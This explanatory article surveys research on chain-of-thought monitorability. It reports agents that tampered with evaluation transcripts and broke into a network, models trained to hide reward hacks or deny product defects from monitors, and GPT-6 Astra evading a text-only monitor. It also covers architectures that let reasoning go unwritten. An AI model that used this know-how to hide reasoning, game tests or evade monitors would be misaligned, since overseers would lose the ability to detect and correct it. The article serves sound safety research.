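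The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (METR, 2026). *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they found successful tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All of it was small in scale, but they couldn't rule out having missed better attempts. The agents had believed that a scorer would read the transcripts. Henry adds that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of the model's activations, so the investigators relied heavily on what the agents had written.

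An earlier alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. After the security tool raised its alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network, but they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

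## How scale and training change what models write down

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, but later models may write less. In September 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that GPT-6 Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and planned to write more about it. Both men co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

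Two months later, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two abilities that could help a model get past a monitor. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can change the form or content of its written reasoning on request.

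Lower perplexity, which means a base model predicts text better, and some architecture changes were associated with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes from these results that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their text. This matters to the company because monitorability is a core part of its safety cases.

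The study calls both measures imperfect proxies, and each can mislead in either direction. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can write in lower case on request may never disguise a plan. A model could also score low on both measures and still leave out something important, as happened with the patient's sex in the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. No-CoT capability indicates how much a model could leave out, and controllability indicates how well it might disguise the rest, but neither measures how likely a monitor is to miss something.

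### Perplexity

A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

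Getting better at predicting text can increase how much a model computes without writing it down, because people leave most of their thinking out of what they publish. A textbook might include 17 × 24 = 408 without showing the working. To predict "408", the model has to multiply within one forward pass or remember the product. It likewise has to compute or remember the next move in a recorded chess game or the printed output of a program. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting these tokens correctly but doesn't let it write out intermediate steps first.

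Such tokens have little effect on the average. Suppose one token in a thousand needs a calculation like this, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. This large improvement in mental arithmetic lowers perplexity by only about 0.4 per cent. Better guesses about spelling and style could lower it just as much without any improvement in arithmetic. The link between perplexity and silent reasoning is therefore plausible in theory, but only tests on real models could show whether it holds.

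draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected the evidence in December and found that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without a chain of thought. The post asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, gives the number of open-weight models in the comparison as 25.

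The correlation doesn't show that perplexity itself is responsible. Developers usually lower it by making models larger and training them on more or better text, and a larger model often has more layers, so it can do more consecutive steps in each pass. This hardly matters for a forecast, because developers will keep doing all of these things. It matters more for a proposal from OpenAI to pace AI development by capping perplexity, because a developer could stay under the cap and still add layers.

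Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated what else would keep improving under such a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of their base models on text written after all the models' training cutoffs. He corrected for differences in tokenizers, since a model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. At a fixed perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall.

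These were reasoning models, so the index includes what they achieve by writing out their reasoning. A cap might therefore slow silent reasoning more than written reasoning, which would help a monitor. But Ivanov didn't test the models without a chain of thought, and he isn't sure his result applies to the leading closed models. He also notes that companies might find ways to raise perplexity artificially. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

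### How long a task fits in one answer

Researchers often measure a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can handle. According to Barlark's digest of the December post, OpenAI's internal model can handle tasks of about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without visible reasoning. If the trend holds, models will be able to do hour-long tasks this way in 2027. These figures are second-hand, and the range is wide enough that the forecast could easily be off by a year.

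Developers also don't always let outsiders switch off a model's reasoning, so the comparison left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10 per cent of the problems. If one of the remaining models reasoned on a problem, its answer counted as wrong, which probably makes those models look weaker than they are.

A task that takes a person 25 minutes may require much less than 25 minutes of consecutive thought, because the person might spend most of the time reading or doing separate calculations that a model can do in parallel. A five-minute task in which every step depends on the last might be harder for a model to do without writing down its reasoning. The time estimate therefore complements opaque serial depth but can't replace it.

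Hard-coding a test's expected result takes a programmer a few minutes, so a model can probably cheat this way without writing down any reasoning. The agents at Hugging Face worked for days, and these estimates give no reason to think a model could plan such an operation in one pass. But a long operation contains many shorter problems, and working out how to falsify a transcript might take a person only 25 minutes.

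*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, since its reasoning is shorter and monitors that read only the text do worse on it.

Perplexity doesn't explain all of the growth in silent reasoning. According to Barlark's account of the post, Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark that models answer without a chain of thought. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less unusual than it is.

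### How well models control their reasoning

In March 2026, eight months before the lifecycle study, OpenAI published more encouraging results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The paper introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model may have to reason entirely in lower case, avoid certain words the problem naturally calls for, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

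The 13 models in the study were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they generally understood it. OpenAI found the poor results reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when a user asks would probably also struggle to keep out signs of a plan.

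Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI also used an automatic search and found prompts that produced more control, but these didn't help much with new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning than smaller ones, although the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model trained on mathematics, the control score fell more than tenfold over the training run. If that had been the general pattern, the training that makes models better at reasoning would also have made it harder for them to disguise their reasoning.

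The November study undermines that hope because it found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The two results don't contradict each other. One possible explanation is that training that rewards only correct answers to maths problems doesn't reward following instructions about style, so the model may lose that skill. Training on a wider range of tasks, many of which reward close attention to instructions, could strengthen it. The March result also came from a single small model, so it isn't strong evidence about models trained by frontier companies.

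In March, OpenAI called the test an early warning, said it didn't understand why the scores were low, and promised to report controllability in future system cards. Not every model scored low. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, stronger than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed when it came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

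Writing in lower case is also very different from hiding a plan. A model that can write in lower case might still fail to hide a plan, while one that is poor at avoiding particular words might be good at giving an innocent reason for a harmful step. OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that had misaligned goals of their own and a reason to evade the monitor.

### How training changes the text without anyone asking

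Training can change what a model writes even if the model can't follow instructions about its reasoning. The effect is clearest when developers reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

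In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This makes it fairly clear that training pressure on the reasoning text caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

OpenAI's answer is to leave the reasoning alone and penalise only bad outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can still train a model to write reasoning that merely looks safe. First, a model that learns to make its output look safe may do the same in its reasoning. Second, because a model writes its output after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking output. When that output earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The paper offers two countermeasures that reduce the problem, so its findings may not be a reason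 to give up on supervising outputs.

Training documents can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it. The model learned to deny the defects and became less open about why, even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning and nobody penalised the model for what it wrote. Pretraining data increasingly includes text about AI monitoring, so something like this could happen by accident.

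Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the text less useful for monitoring. Some researchers had reported that monitorability improves early in training on problems with checkable answers, without being a goal of the training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and subjects. They found that the improvement does occur but depends heavily on the training data, including its diversity, so developers can't count on it.

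### Rewarding informative reasoning

If training can make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor, it might also make one more useful. The obvious method, rewarding the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, requires knowing in advance what the monitor should look for and gives the model a particular monitor to learn to fool. Anwar and colleagues use a more general reward, based on how much the chain of thought reveals about the output that follows.

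Their measure is conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. It is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt n times, which gives n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is:

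r(i) = (1 / length of o(i)) × [ log p(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log( average over k of p(o(i) | x, z(k)) ) ]

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for a coding task, and one of them leads to a program that just returns the expected test results. The probability that the model writes this program is 0.8 after that chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the part in brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.16. If all four chains of thought were so bland that the program had a probability of 0.25 after each, the reward would be zero.

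Anwar and colleagues changed this basic reward in two ways. They capped it at the level reached by the top quarter of chains of thought for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without the penalty, the model could earn the reward through a private code, such as writing "careful" before honest programs and "thorough" before rigged ones.

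They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. The first was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason in fewer tokens. The second was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on coding tests while a monitor watched its reasoning. The third was the model that had learned from documents to deny product defects.

| Degraded model | Measure | Before | After |
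| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortened reasoning | Average of judged coverage and legibility (0–4) | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Cheating coder | Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating coder | Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defect denier | Responses that denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Defect denier | Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model had scored 3.79 before its reasoning was shortened, so the method recovered 56 per cent of the loss on that set of science questions while keeping 80 per cent of the saving in tokens. On competition maths it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss. The results were stronger for the other two models. The share of the coder's programs that cheated without the monitor catching them fell from about 85 to 17 per cent, and the share of the third model's responses with denials the monitor missed fell from about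 34 to 2 per cent.

The penalty made a large difference to the coder. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating but flagged 20.1 per cent of the other programs, compared with 3.9 per cent with it. Only 20.7 per cent of the programs were correct without the penalty, compared with 48.6 per cent with it. The penalty isn't always an improvement, though, because training the third model without it eliminated the denials.

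The method also worked on models that nobody had degraded. Anwar and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors predict from part of its reasoning whether its response would be safe. On one set, the better of two text monitors improved from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A probe on the model's activations improved too. On another set, predictions improved even though the rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, so the gains don't depend on the model becoming safer.

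### Coverage or prediction

A text that predicts the output better doesn't necessarily contain more of the reasoning behind it. A model could decide on its answer in its activations, write a draft of it in the chain of thought and then copy out the draft. The mutual information between the draft and the output would be very high, but the draft would contain none of the computation that led to the decision. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same objective. They say they didn't see it in practice, and suggest that a model usually hasn't settled its output when it starts to reason.

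The earlier paper also proves that mutual information is necessary for a chain of thought to help a monitor, but not sufficient. If Y is the property the monitor cares about, the total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part is the information the text gives about Y, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the output. A model could raise the total by listing its variable names in advance, which would not help a monitor determine whether the program cheats.

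The proof assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. That holds for whether a program cheats, but not for whether a model is sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look identical to an honest one. A patient's sex could also influence a diagnosis without making the reasoning any less predictive of the diagnosis. The reward gives a model no particular reason to mention such influences, yet a monitor most needs the text in these cases because the output won't reveal them.

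Anwar and colleagues did test whether the text affected the model's output. For the cheating coder, they had one version of the model write code from another version's chains of thought. Most of the improvement came from the new chains of thought, which led even the original model to write correct code. The code therefore depended on the text, but this mainly shows that the model had switched to better reasoning and behaviour, which they call replacement. They distinguish it from revelation, where the model behaves as before but now discloses that behaviour in its reasoning. An overseer would welcome either, but only revelation exposes a strategy that the model still has.

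They also measured the share of chains of thought in which adding at least one stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On hard science questions, this share rose from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent in the model with shortened reasoning. The margins of error overlap, and most chains of thought still contained no such stretch after the training. On a set of ethical judgments, the share rose from 15 to 18 per cent while the reasoning became almost twice as long. This is weak evidence of better coverage, much weaker than the evidence that the text became more predictive.

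The training also doesn't remove a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. It makes the model more likely to write informative reasoning, but doesn't change how much the model needs to write, which depends on pretraining and the architecture. Anwar and colleagues have yet to test whether the gains last through later training or hold up when a model is under pressure to evade a monitor. They also don't know whether the method works on stronger agents whose reasoning unintentionally became less informative.

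## Models that loop their layers or reason in vectors

A model has to write less if it can do more steps between one token and the next, and developers can make that possible by changing the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds a vector from its last layer back into its first instead of producing a token. Both widen the bottleneck that forces long reasoning into the text, but by very different amounts.

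### Depth and the return path

A transformer with 40 layers can do at most 40 steps in a row, one per layer, before it has to write a token. If it runs the whole stack four times per token, the output of layer 40 goes back into layer 1 three times, and the longest chain grows to 160 steps. In the earlier example, checking whether 17 × 24 − 8 is a perfect square needed 90 layers, so it didn't fit into 80, but it would fit into 160.

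If each loop keeps its own cache, the looped model passes information between positions like an ordinary transformer with 160 layers. In the third loop, layer 5 can read what it stored at earlier positions during the third loop, but not what it stored there during the fourth. A result that the model hasn't written down can still only move up through the 160 layer steps, after which it has to go through a token.

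Developers lose this limit if they save memory by sharing the cache between loops. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* gives the example of a model with ten loops and cache space for five. Loop 1 at the next position reads a result from loop 6, so the unwritten chain can get longer with every token. However, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model, tried this and found that it halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

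Latent reasoning is designed to remove the limit. In Coconut, a method that Meta published in 2024, the model's last hidden state replaces the next input token. If a 40-layer model reasons this way for 100 steps, the chain of computation is 4,000 layers long, and each further step adds another 40.

| Design, over 100 positions | Longest unwritten chain | What returns from the last layer to the first |
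| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 layers, run once per token | 40 | One token per position |
| 40 layers, run four times per token | 160 | A vector three times within each position, then one token |
| 40 layers, vector in place of each token | 4,000 | A vector at every position |

Sheffield and colleagues also count several less obvious designs as latent reasoning. One trains the model to reason in invented tokens that have no connection to human language. Another feeds back a blend of several tokens' vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. They also include the full-bandwidth transformer because it feeds back a vector along with each token, although someone monitoring it would still see ordinary text.

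### Why developers want them

Looping saves memory because the same layers are reused. Raschka explains that 22 layers run twice need about half as many layer weights as 44 separate layers, though they need just as much computation and just as large a cache. The saved memory can still be used to build a better model. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models with matched computation per token, parameter count and cache, and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to predict text equally well. An earlier study found that looping hardly changes how many facts a model can store but improves its multi-step mathematics.

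Latent reasoning has a different attraction, which is that it avoids turning each vector into a single word and losing most of the information in it. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) argued that a model that reasons in its internal states needs no special training data, works with short contexts, and can do kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Their model, Huginn, is a looped transformer, so it can also write out a chain of thought.

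Huginn and the Universal Transformer, which introduced the basic idea in 2018, are now mainly of historical interest. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops, and could run with 64. Later models use far fewer. ByteDance's Ouro uses four, while Nanbeige4.2-3B and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, both from July 2026, use two. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model slightly, but too little to justify adding it. Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, takes this as a sign that using few loops is currently the efficient choice, but knows of no direct test on frontier-scale models.

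Feeding vectors across positions is less mature. The full-bandwidth transformer shortened a 1-billion-parameter base model's reasoning on a set of maths problems without reducing its accuracy, but Raschka notes that the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

### More loops in the same model

Some looped models let the user choose the number of loops, so researchers can change a model's depth without retraining it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did this in October in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), using two Ouro reasoning models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro was the only open model family they knew of that offered this option and could reason well. They ran both models with the default four loops, then with six and eight. They didn't test the models with two loops because the output kept repeating at that setting.

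All eight tasks included information in the prompt that could influence the answer. In five, it was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and in the other three it was a condition the model was supposed to take into account. A monitor judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on this information. A score of 100 per cent means that the share of correct answers the monitor flagged was at least as large as the share that was due to the information. The researchers also ran each task with an instruction to hide the influence, and again with a warning that a monitor was looking for it.

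With an instruction to conceal, the scores fell on three of the five answer tasks. These are the figures for the smaller model:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The larger model's scores also fell on these tasks. The scores stayed roughly steady on health and safety questions and on the three tasks with an added condition.

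Across all the tasks, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or reasoning length, so the deeper models were not just getting more answers wrong or writing less. They did write differently about the user's guess. One puzzle asked which of five students wrote which chapter of a philosophy book. With four loops, the model's reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times and treated it as the target. With six loops, it referred to the guess 6 times, mostly using it as a check. With eight loops, it did not refer to the guess at all, and the answer was the same.

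The weights and questions stayed the same throughout, so differences in training data or model size can't explain the drop. This makes the experiment much more informative than comparisons between separately built models. Wang and colleagues also made such a comparison, in which Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 79 per cent when told to conceal, against 66 to 79 per cent for six ordinary models. They conclude that looping alone doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. They also cite a September forum post by Nick Kuhn and others, who found monitoring less robust for deep recurrent models than for ordinary ones in one setting.

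The Ouro result is harder to apply to larger models. Six and eight loops are more than Ouro's default, so some of the change may come from running the model in an unfamiliar way. The models' steady accuracy makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. The scores are also noisy because the logic task had only 50 questions and the researchers ran each one four times, far fewer than in OpenAI's intervention tests.

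A bigger limitation is that nobody trained these models to use eight loops. A frontier company would train its model at full depth with a lot of reinforcement learning, and the model might then learn to do things in its loops that Ouro never does. The planted guesses also require little reasoning to follow. The experiment shows that extra depth can make it easier for a small model to leave out an influence when told to. It doesn't show whether depth would let a large model hide a long plan.

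### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development. Kahn (2026) writes in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* that only part of the model is looped. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Many of the experts who raised the alarm were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself.

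Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting weaker for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Raschka thinks it very probably does, though a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement just as well. Arike guesses three or four loops.

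If the figure covers a whole task, it rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether the figure is the depth per token or the depth over everything the model generates. OpenAI also hasn't said how Astra's cache works. One commenter replied that if Astra did share its cache between loops, OpenAI's statements would be close to lies.

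Greenblatt raised a different objection, that the statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI had set low and could easily increase. He asked whether a little fine-tuning would let Astra run much deeper and perform better, and whether the new design made it more natural to add depth in the next training run. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, because making it deeper means training a deeper model from the start. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops while training Huginn so that whoever runs the model can choose the number afterwards.

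OpenAI's 3 September system card confirmed that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it writes less. But on two sets of tasks, Astra was harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. In these cases, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave seemingly independent reasons for them. Ouro behaved similarly with extra loops, but Astra had not been told to conceal anything.

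The card also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade a monitor:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a chain of thought (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about its form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
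| Deliberately wrong answers that a text-only monitor caught, when the model was told to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

In one case, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. In another test, just learning about a monitor that read only its reasoning made Astra write much less. Some of its successful attacks contained no reasoning at all. A monitor that also saw its actions caught all of those attacks.

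Other results suggest that Astra still has to write out long reasoning. OpenAI told it to work secretly, during a programming task, on maths problems that it needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the hidden work. Astra apparently couldn't disguise that much reasoning as something else or do it all in its activations, as one would expect of a model whose depth is still limited.

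### Did the architecture cause it?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra controls its written reasoning so well. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's assurance doesn't cover the jump in what Astra can solve without writing, and its later study of the model lifecycle linked some architecture changes to the ability to solve problems this way. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the jump is unclear, but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

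A rough calculation shows why they might be right. Arike cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle problems twice as long without a chain of thought. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about three doublings, which would take a little over twice as many layers, so a modest increase in depth could in principle produce a jump this large. But the estimate is shaky, and it concerns separate layers, which probably help more than repeated ones. Sol's depth is also secret, and AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

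Another test used long chains of simple arithmetic, with reasoning switched off. Astra managed chains about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still beat the other models by a factor of about three on versions designed to block them. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra must be using each layer much better than GPT-4 did, but training could have produced that improvement without any loops.

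Raschka also doubts that looping causes Astra's shorter reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results, but people don't conclude from this that Sol is dangerously opaque. This is a fair point about length, but it doesn't explain why Astra's longer reasoning still left out planted influences on some tasks.

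The architecture may have contributed a lot or very little. OpenAI could find out by training and comparing two models that differ only in whether they loop their layers, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

### A firm limit or measured increases

Hashim reports that some people see any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance as "crossing the Rubicon", because a norm against such steps is easier to defend before anyone has broken it. This argument for a firm limit on depth doesn't depend on Astra being dangerous. A limit would also be easy to apply before training starts.

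The alternative is to allow deeper models as long as monitoring keeps up. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an August 2026 forum discussion about reasoning in vectors (commonly called neuralese), argues that this might fail. Someone would have to decide whether monitoring had improved enough, and the contributor thinks that decision would always be biased towards deployment. If monitoring fell short, the company would have to change the architecture and repeat an extremely expensive training run. The contributor expects companies to choose a cheaper remedy instead, such as a bit of fine-tuning to "fix" the model's reasoning.

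Experts in circuit complexity consulted by Geoffrey Irving have so far agreed that a limit on serial depth must be very low to achieve much. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "fake". Fabien Roger had earlier proposed a far looser limit, counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypassed the text. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times and still qualify.

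The case for measured increases starts with the fact that looping adds depth, just as extra layers do. A 32-layer model run twice is as deep as a 64-layer model run once, and Arike suspects the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute. A ban on loops would forbid only the looped model. A limit on depth would treat both models the same, but it wouldn't address the other causes of Astra's decline, such as the control it gained through reinforcement learning.

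Advocates of measured increases want companies to publish evidence along the way. Besides reports on depth, Redwood Research asks companies to state which architectures they consider risky and what test results would show them to be safe. The tests would include fine-tuning a model to carry out a harmful side task without revealing it in its reasoning, and outside experts would review the results about every six months. Redwood includes research prototypes in its request because a company can abandon a design more easily before scaling it up. According to TNW, the EU's code of practice already has companies file reports on monitorability with the AI Office.

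OpenAI has also promised a limit, but on losses of monitorability rather than on depth. It says it won't accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said where the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the next model has crossed it.

How much extra depth would be dangerous may depend on how much depth a model needs to falsify its transcript. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to devise a robust way of faking tool calls, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do, but thinks ten or twenty times that depth might be. These are guesses, but if they are right, a looped model could reach a dangerous depth by turning up Greenblatt's dial. Open models double in depth every three or four years, so without looping they would take a decade or more to reach it.

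The argument for a firm limit is therefore strongest for models that reason in vectors instead of, or alongside, tokens, because their depth grows with the length of the task and tests on short problems would not show how deep they can get. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs its layers twice and is still no deeper than an ordinary large transformer.

### Reading the state after each pass

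Looping might make a model easier to monitor in one way, because the model's state passes through the same point on every loop. The last layer's output has to be in a form that the first layer can use, so a method that reads the state after one loop might also work after the others. Some designs already decode the state at that point. Huginn can stop early when two successive loops give nearly the same next-token prediction, and Ouro has a learned gate that selects which loop should supply the output. However, a next-token prediction doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

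*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for readable step-by-step reasoning in the internal states of Huginn, a model that loops its layers. The researchers gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to reply with only the answer. They ran the loop 16 times, for a total of 68 layers including those before and after the loop, and tried to decode the state after each layer. If the model reasoned step by step, 17 should have appeared before 34. They found that the interpretability of the states changed abruptly from one layer to the next, so a monitor couldn't read every layer in the same way.

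The Jacobian lens has also given readings in Ouro. Deleting a concept during one loop of that model had no effect because later loops computed it again. This repetition could give a monitor several chances to notice the concept.

A probe can score perfectly on a looped model without detecting any reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the model's state separated the cases perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. A single bit recording whether the leak was present did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.99. The probes didn't need to detect any reasoning, because the answer was already in the input. Researchers who claim to read a looped model's reasoning need to run the same controls.

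The most encouraging evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google model with a different architecture. It revises a whole passage repeatedly, passing vectors from one revision to the next along with the text. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue they can often work out what these vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues think this work is worth doing but unlikely to replace written reasoning fully, and they expect it to become less effective as models get larger.

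## Bottlenecks built into the model or the monitor

Nobody designed written reasoning or the J-space to help a monitor, and further training could weaken either one. Developers could instead build a narrow, labelled channel into either the model or the monitor.

A bottleneck in the model limits the model's own computation, while one in the monitor limits only what the observer reads. If the upper layers received only a list of 32 concepts, anything missing from the list could not affect what those layers did. A monitor might compress an activation into a short list or a paragraph, but the model still computes with all 8,192 numbers, including whatever the summary left out. Only a bottleneck in the model can ensure that the summary includes everything the upper layers use. A bottleneck in the monitor is much easier to adopt, because developers can add it to a finished model without making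 the model less capable.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One data set in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) consists of bird photographs labelled with 112 physical traits. The first part of the model predicts the traits, and the second uses them to choose among 200 species. If the model gets a trait wrong, a person can correct it, which should improve the choice of species.

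Koh and colleagues, who gave the design its current form in 2020, described three ways to train it. Developers can train the two parts separately, each on the true labels. They can train the first part and then teach the second to work from its predictions. Or they can train both together to minimise

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is very small, the first part learns to output whatever helps the second, and the concept labels may stop meaning much.

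A list of 112 traits may be enough to identify a bird, but a language model has to write about any subject, so it needs a much longer list and some way to handle whatever the list omits.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has tried this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the vector h that comes out of the last of its 32 layers goes through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

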